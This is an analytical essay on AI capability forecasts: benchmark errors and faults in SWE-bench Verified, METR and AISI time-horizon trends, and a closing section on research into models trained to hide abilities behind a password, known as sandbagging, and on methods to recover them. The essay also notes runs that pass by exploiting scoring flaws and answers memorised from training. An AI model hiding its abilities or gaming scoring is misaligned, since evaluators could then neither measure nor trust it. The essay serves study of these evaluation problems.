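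Epoch AI suggested two reasons for the low forecasts after reading a few dozen respondents' explanations. Some respondents had called the benchmark hard without extending its past trend. Others had expected companies to keep high scores quiet, since strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. That expectation turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable, because the record public score depends on what companies publish.

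Neither reason can explain most of the error. Pimpale and colleagues only extended trends, without guessing what companies would disclose, yet their forecast was only 4 points higher than the survey's.

Out-of-date starting scores explain more of the error. Survey respondents read that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% multiplies the odds of success by about 3. The same increase in odds from 45% gives 71%, which would have removed nearly half of the survey's error, assuming the two starting scores came from similar tests. Pimpale and colleagues started even lower, with the best model solving 20% of the tasks in their own scaffold, although their high-elicitation forecast also used public results.

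The high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been partly due to an inflated starting score. After the o3 announcement, the survey gave a best score of 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues later refused to count it because o3 had used five attempts per problem and the question allowed one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%.

The remaining possible explanation is reasoning models and the extra compute they use while running. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method ignored this change and might be too conservative. Only two of their 17 models, o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models, and o1 had no Cybench result, so their Cybench curve was based almost entirely on non-reasoning models. With ten attempts per task, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose quickly, from 35.9% for a model released in February 2025 to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

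This is the most plausible explanation for the shared error, but a final score isn't enough to confirm it. Chat ratings may have risen faster than the straight line predicted, or models with a given rating may have become better at hacking. Refitting each step to the models of 2025 would show which happened. If the error came from the second step, which predicts hacking performance from ratings, a better forecast of chat ratings would not have helped.

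The forecast's timing was also off. Pimpale and colleagues expected a Cybench score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran. Even if it had failed all five omitted tasks, it would have scored 87.5%, so before the interval began it had either reached 90% or come within 2.5 percentage points of it.

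### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

If reasoning models improved faster than the old trend, SWE-bench Verified scores should also have beaten the forecasts, but they fell short, which puzzled Epoch AI. It thought respondents had been broadly right to argue that reasoning models suited the test and that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it. It doubted that faulty questions had kept scores at about 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

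OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported many more faults. OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

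That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, below both forecasts and close to the actual record of 80.9%.

Models can still solve some of the faulty problems, especially if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found signs that all the frontier models it tested had encountered some of the problems or solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared only in a later version of the software.

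Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, so the record score gives only a rough idea of how well models could fix software. If the other 418 problems are sound, the record-holder solved between 77% of them, if it also solved every faulty problem, and 97%, if it solved none of the faulty ones. The forecasts of 87% and 88% fall within this range. They were higher than the published score, but nobody can tell from that score whether they overestimated or underestimated progress in software engineering.

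The same doubt applies to other forecasts that used the benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on it surprisingly slow, because the group had predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. The doubt also applies to Pimpale and colleagues' apparently successful forecast of 90% around March 2026. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that April, but if OpenAI's count is right, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems.

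Changes in testing can also look like progress. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI retested existing models. A trend line through the old and new results would therefore show a jump caused by the upgrade.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. A model that scores 80.3% must be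 passing some of these broken problems.

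## Task-length trends and how they depend on the test

As benchmark scores near 100%, they stop distinguishing the best models, and forecasters have to switch to a harder test with a new scale. METR tried to avoid this by measuring models by human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The scale has no fixed ceiling, so one trend line can run from the models of 2019 to those of today. Forecasters extend that line, so its slope matters more to them than any single point.

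### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the *geometric mean* of the successful times, which averages ratios instead of differences. Attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
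2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR's staff then look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

One way to write the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t / h)))

where t is the task's length, h the 50% horizon, and s how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Suppose h is two hours and s is 0.7. The model then succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. It still succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks.

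Results on individual tasks fit the curve less closely. METR initially estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR times people who are new to the project, so two hours is how long a new employee or freelancer would need. Someone who knew the code might need much less. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

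### The seven-month doubling and its revision

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

In January 2026, METR revised the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, so the other lengths are estimates.

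With METR's new tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. METR did not rerun the oldest models, so this trend combines old and new results. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89, although the models tested were mostly the same as before. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

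Differences of this size matter a lot after a year. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours.

| Doubling time | Five hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 196 days | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours |
| 89 days | 86 hours |

Two forecasters who both use METR's data and agree on the time horizon of today's best model could still differ by a factor of five on next year's. An early 2026 post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the newest models and predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Results through the spring of 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

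### Which errors change the slope

If every task really took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

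Errors that grow with task length are more serious for a forecaster. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The newest models, the ones that reach those tasks, would then get horizons that are too low, and the trend would be too flat. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The estimated lengths of the 26 untimed long tasks could cause an error in either direction.

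Longer tasks are not always harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

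GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in early 2025, so models crossed the flat stretch while the trend seemed to be speeding up. This may account for part of the fast growth in 2024, but not for the growth in 2025, which was all above the flat stretch. The best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months that year, a doubling time of less than four months, though both horizon estimates have wide intervals.

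### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published a forecast of the horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than the trend, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked too low by early March. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Steady growth from 5 hours to 24 over the year would have reached only about 7 hours by then. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from 12 hours, it would reach 32 hours by the end of December.

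However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone doesn't refute the forecast. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, doubling every seven months would bring it to only about 14 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra would have been too optimistic. Cotra relied more on individual results than on the estimate. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. Other agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

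When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The median of Cotra's forecast is above 16 hours, so METR's test could not settle whether the forecast was accurate.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of the test for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That would put the outcome above Cotra's median, but Todd extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores rather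 than timing tasks.

Cotra also doubts that the scale is still meaningful at such lengths. Several people can divide up a month-long software project fairly well, but they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. METR excludes work that splits trivially into independent parts, because a set of a thousand one-hour problems only tests the ability to solve one-hour problems. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can handle 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

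### Ten tasks outside the test

In January, Cotra had also named ten tasks, two in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each area by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. Cotra scored the tasks as of 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
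|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not met, but possible by the end of the year |
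| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably met | Make an outstanding text adventure or visual novel: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: met | Write a publishable research paper from scratch: unclear |

Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of the forecast, both kinds of game task a little ahead, and logistics and video about on schedule. For the research paper task, AI had proved new theorems, but it was less clear that a model could write them up well enough on its own.

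Cotra's probabilities add up to about five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. The table shows two clear successes, or four if the two most favourable judgements count, so the milestones arrived at most slightly early. Cotra estimated that they were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, based on a sense of how close the unmet ones were to being met. Cotra also notes that these tasks are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

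### AI 2027, a forecast that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite error. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and made numerical predictions about the progress leading up to that. In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calculated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 13 months would take 20. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

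The group got 65% by averaging within categories such as compute and revenue, then averaging the categories, but a plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was well behind.

The forecast's grade on time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with the group's published graph or with its model. The graph, which showed the 80% horizon, was drawn incorrectly and did not match the model. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model predicted.

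The forecast of how much AI speeds up software research was too high mainly because it started from an overestimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which the group later lowered. An error in the starting value also carried through to the Cybench forecast.

### The UK's cyber tests

AISI applies the same method to computer security. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons on a private set of self-contained tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under those conditions.

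In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for models since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 over a year, and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

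The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Time horizons for the newest models are harder to estimate, because fitting the curve requires some long tasks that the model fails, and almost none were left. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed people on few of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

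A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview outperformed the one AISI had tested first. It completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI considers this a notable gain without a new model release, so a trend based on release dates would miss it.

### Why the token budget changes the slope

AISI used a low token limit to keep its results comparable over the years, accepting that this understates what the models can do. If newer models gain more from extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found, the limit also makes the measured trend less steep. AISI's token-budget experiments show how large this effect is.

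AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens.

In AISI's example, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At the same rate, another 30 points would take more than five doublings, bringing the budget to about 2.4 billion tokens. The runs were fairly cheap, with an average cost of about $10 and a maximum below $60 at the 50-million-token limit, though a full evaluation needs many of them.

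AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared task-length trends at different token budgets. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three models come out six months apart.

| Model | Horizon with a small budget | Large budget, if all gain equally | Large budget, if newer models gain more |
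|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Second | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Third | 40 minutes | 160 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |

In the third column, every horizon is four times as long as with the small budget, and the doubling time doesn't change. In the last column, the gain grows from 2 times to 3 times and then 4.5 times, so the line becomes about 60% steeper.

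AISI found two reasons why newer models gain more from a larger token budget. First, the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A model with a ten-minute horizon loses little because it would fail those tasks anyway, while a model that could do ten hours of work runs out of tokens on the tasks that would distinguish it from weaker models. Second, older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer attempts mostly used more tokens without improving the results.

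If the 4.7-month trend steepened by 60%, task length would double every 2.9 months. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because AISI fitted the two trends to different periods. The fixed budget is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the larger one is more useful for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do next year. Falling prices per token may make still larger budgets realistic.

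The 60% figure can't be applied directly to METR's trend, because METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not keep helping on all software tasks.

### Did progress speed up?

Revised task lists, stretches where task difficulty stays flat, and token limits can all change the slope of a trend without any change in the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared four measures of progress: METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

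Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It backtested them much as Pimpale and colleagues had, and scored each curve mainly on its error over the six months after the data it was fitted to.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating. These two possibilities give similar forecasts over a few months but very different ones over two years.

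METR's change of tasks can't explain an acceleration that also appears in the mathematics index. The acceleration may still be limited to certain kinds of work, because reasoning models arrived along with more compute per answer and more training on problems whose solutions a program can check. WeirdML, which allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The acceleration in mathematics and programming looks real, but there is much less evidence about other kinds of work.

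### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported signs of a second speed-up. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts that share at about 80%.

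The earlier period in the comparison began in March 2024, so it includes the first reasoning models. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times and describes the result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The scenario can therefore overestimate the pace of progress in most of its measured predictions while underestimating it in one of the most important.

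The results from Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single step at Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. Telling a step from a steeper slope requires results from later models. METR had results for three unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Those models finished training between July and October 2026, and their scores support the steeper slope.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding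 up the company's research but says it is hard to state by how much, and Cotra asks for far more concrete evidence.

The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives two rival explanations. Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows that such estimates are a poor measure of the pace of research as a whole.

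Public time horizons don't yet show a second speed-up. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. If Anthropic's index and the time horizon kept their earlier relationship, a 1.9-fold acceleration in the index would bring the doubling time closer to two months. But Mythos Preview was at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so a faster trend might not have shown up.

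### Work inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for real tasks, and these are much lower than benchmark horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project and uses tasks with clear goals. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

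Models show weak judgement in METR's newest test too. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Agents are still improving quickly at work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

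These figures give rough horizons if we take three and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fit the kind of curve METR uses to each month's pair of results. The 50% horizon is then about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, though these two figures lie far outside the range of the data. At these rates, the 50% horizon would double every five months and the 80% horizon about every year and a half. In METR's own data the two trends are very similar, so a forecaster who had seen only the benchmark would have no reason to expect different growth rates.

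## Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

When AISI raised its token budgets, it found that its standard tests had missed part of what the models could do. It still didn't know how much the larger budgets missed, because an evaluator can normally compare one elicitation attempt only with another, not with the model's true ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew each model's score with the password, they could tell how much a method had missed:

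share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% without the password, 80% with it and 70% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

### How the locked models performed

To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on two sets of answers. The model learned to give good answers when the prompt began and ended with the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Four-fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to give good answers only when it saw the right one.

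They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, which came from GPT-4 for the code and mathematics tasks.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Close to the score with the password; one demonstration often recovered most of the gap |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Close to the score with the password; eight demonstrations recovered most of the gap |
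| Explaining faults in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Large gains from a few demonstrations, but well short of the score with the password |
| MMLU exam questions | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Close to the score with the password, after a few hundred examples |

The figure of eight comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk by one of the researchers, Krasheninnikov (2024). The locked model's shortfall on explaining faults disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned to imitate, but a real evaluator wouldn't have that strong model.

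Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. In mathematics, demonstrations from one level of difficulty also restored performance at the other levels. This would help an evaluator whose experts can write solutions only to the easier problems.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many answers were used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from that test.

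An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its successes. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. If the locked model gets 10% of problems right, all 64 answers can be correct. If it gets 1% right, only about six of them are. At 0.01%, the model would produce about three correct answers in all 32,000 attempts, unless it improved along the way.

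Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap on both code tasks when the imitated weak model was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where Pythia 1B almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce.

### Why demonstrations can succeed where prompts fail

A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the rule the model learned during locking still applies. For the exam questions, Greenblatt and colleagues included a correctly answered example in the locking prompts, so the model learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct answer. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it can change the rule. The model already has the skill and only has to learn when to use it, which takes far less training than learning mathematics would.

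Krasheninnikov attributes the larger number of examples for MMLU to the length of the answers, since a multiple-choice answer gives the model only about one token to learn from. As a rough calculation, suppose the strong behaviour gives the right letter 60% of the time and the weak behaviour 40%. Each correct answer then favours the strong behaviour by 1.5 to 1, and it takes about 17 answers to favour it by 1,000 to 1. If a written solution has 100 tokens and each is just 10% more likely under the strong behaviour, a single solution favours it by nearly 14,000 to 1. Actual training uses evidence less efficiently, but long answers still have an advantage.

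### The Elicitation Game and its revision

Hofstätter and colleagues extended the experiment in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They locked models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions and write code, and added a stronger lock called *circuit-breaking*, which uses further training to divert the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They compared prompting and fine-tuning with *activation steering*, which changes those activations directly while the model runs.

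Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover hidden abilities by prompting or fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering failed, and Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning.

A later comparison complicates that recommendation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested several methods on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Its fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters.

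| Method | Accuracy, password lock | Accuracy, circuit-breaking lock |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 55.2% |

An evaluator who had only the password-locked model would have chosen prompting, which did about as well on the circuit-broken model as guessing among four options. Fine-tuning's weak result in the first column is surprising after the near-complete recoveries of 2024. Too few training examples could explain it, since multiple-choice locks needed hundreds. Trying several methods and keeping the best result is safer than relying on a general ranking of methods.

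Le and colleagues revised the verdict on steering. They recorded a model's activations when it answered well and when it answered badly, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. Ordinary steering pushes the activations some distance along that direction. Their method, *reference-grafting*, sets the position to the value it has when the model answers well:

new activation = h − (h · v)v + t × v

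Here h is the original activation, v has length 1, and t is the position recorded during good answers. The second term removes the old position and the third adds the new one.

In a small version of Qwen2.5, the position was −28 with the ability locked and 68 with it unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about 31, then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, left it below that threshold and recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap. A push that is too small can fail for the same reason.

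Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% for one version of Mistral 7B, 94% for another and 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It also worked on three models whose coding ability was locked, but Le and colleagues had built those locks themselves, and much simpler steering undid much of the locking. Grafting failed on circuit-broken models.

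These percentages measure something slightly different from the 2024 ones. In the password-locked tests, Le and colleagues used the password to record the good answers from which they calculated v and t. An evaluator who doesn't know the password needs another way to get the model to answer well a few times. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples could work, and two to five pairs of good and bad answers were enough to find the direction. But if nobody has yet seen the model use an ability, the evaluator may not be able to get even one good answer.

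### Restoring an ability or teaching it

If a model improves after fine-tuning, the training may have restored an ability or taught a new one. Researchers can tell which by entering the password if the model is locked, but they can't check an ordinary model this way. Greenblatt and colleagues define having an ability as showing it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary.

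Fine-tuning needs a similar limit on how much the training may supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy alone can't provide it. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more data. They propose measuring how much the model learned on the way, by adding up its extra loss over the first pass through the training examples:

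excess description length = sum over examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which is a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model drops to 0.2 bits after five examples, so its total excess loss, measured above the final 0.2 bits, is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily to the end, so its excess loss averages 0.9 bits per example and totals 900 bits. The first model almost certainly had most of the ability already, and the second probably had to learn it.

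Experiments support the distinction between restoring an ability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* reports that, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, restoring an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many parameters training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

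A low total doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues note that learning the answer format causes a quick early improvement, so a model may seem to recover an ability when it has only learned to reply with a single letter. The measure also averages over typical questions, so a skill that matters on one question in a thousand adds little to the total even if training taught it from scratch.

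Some cases need little measurement. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes training in which the model can already produce the desired behaviour reliably, as with many kinds of formatting and style. Demonstrations and rewards then have much the same effect, because both make an already likely behaviour more likely.

### From deliberate locks to unused abilities

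The 2024 locks may have been unusually easy to undo because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of the models specifically to give good answers on the task. An ability that a model picked up incidentally from its training text may be less prominent, and they expect it to take more examples to bring out. On two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when they fine-tuned the locked model on the weak model's answers, so training without good demonstrations undid part of the lock.

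They also tested whether adding a lock after training makes it weaker. They trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, locking some after training and others from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how an ability might be hidden in a model thousands of times larger.

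In another respect, a deliberately locked ability is harder to elicit. Developers train the model not to show it in response to ordinary prompts, while an ability the model merely doesn't use may need only clearer instructions or a request to work step by step. A method that fails to unlock a circuit-broken model may therefore still work on an ordinary one.

Even the successful methods depend on how the ability was hidden. Le and colleagues found that the direction for undoing a lock trained into a model was almost unrelated to the direction for a model that had only been told to answer wrongly, and neither direction worked in the other case. Nobody knows which of these cases an unused ability resembles more, or whether it has any such direction.

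I would therefore not carry over the recovery percentages to commercial models.

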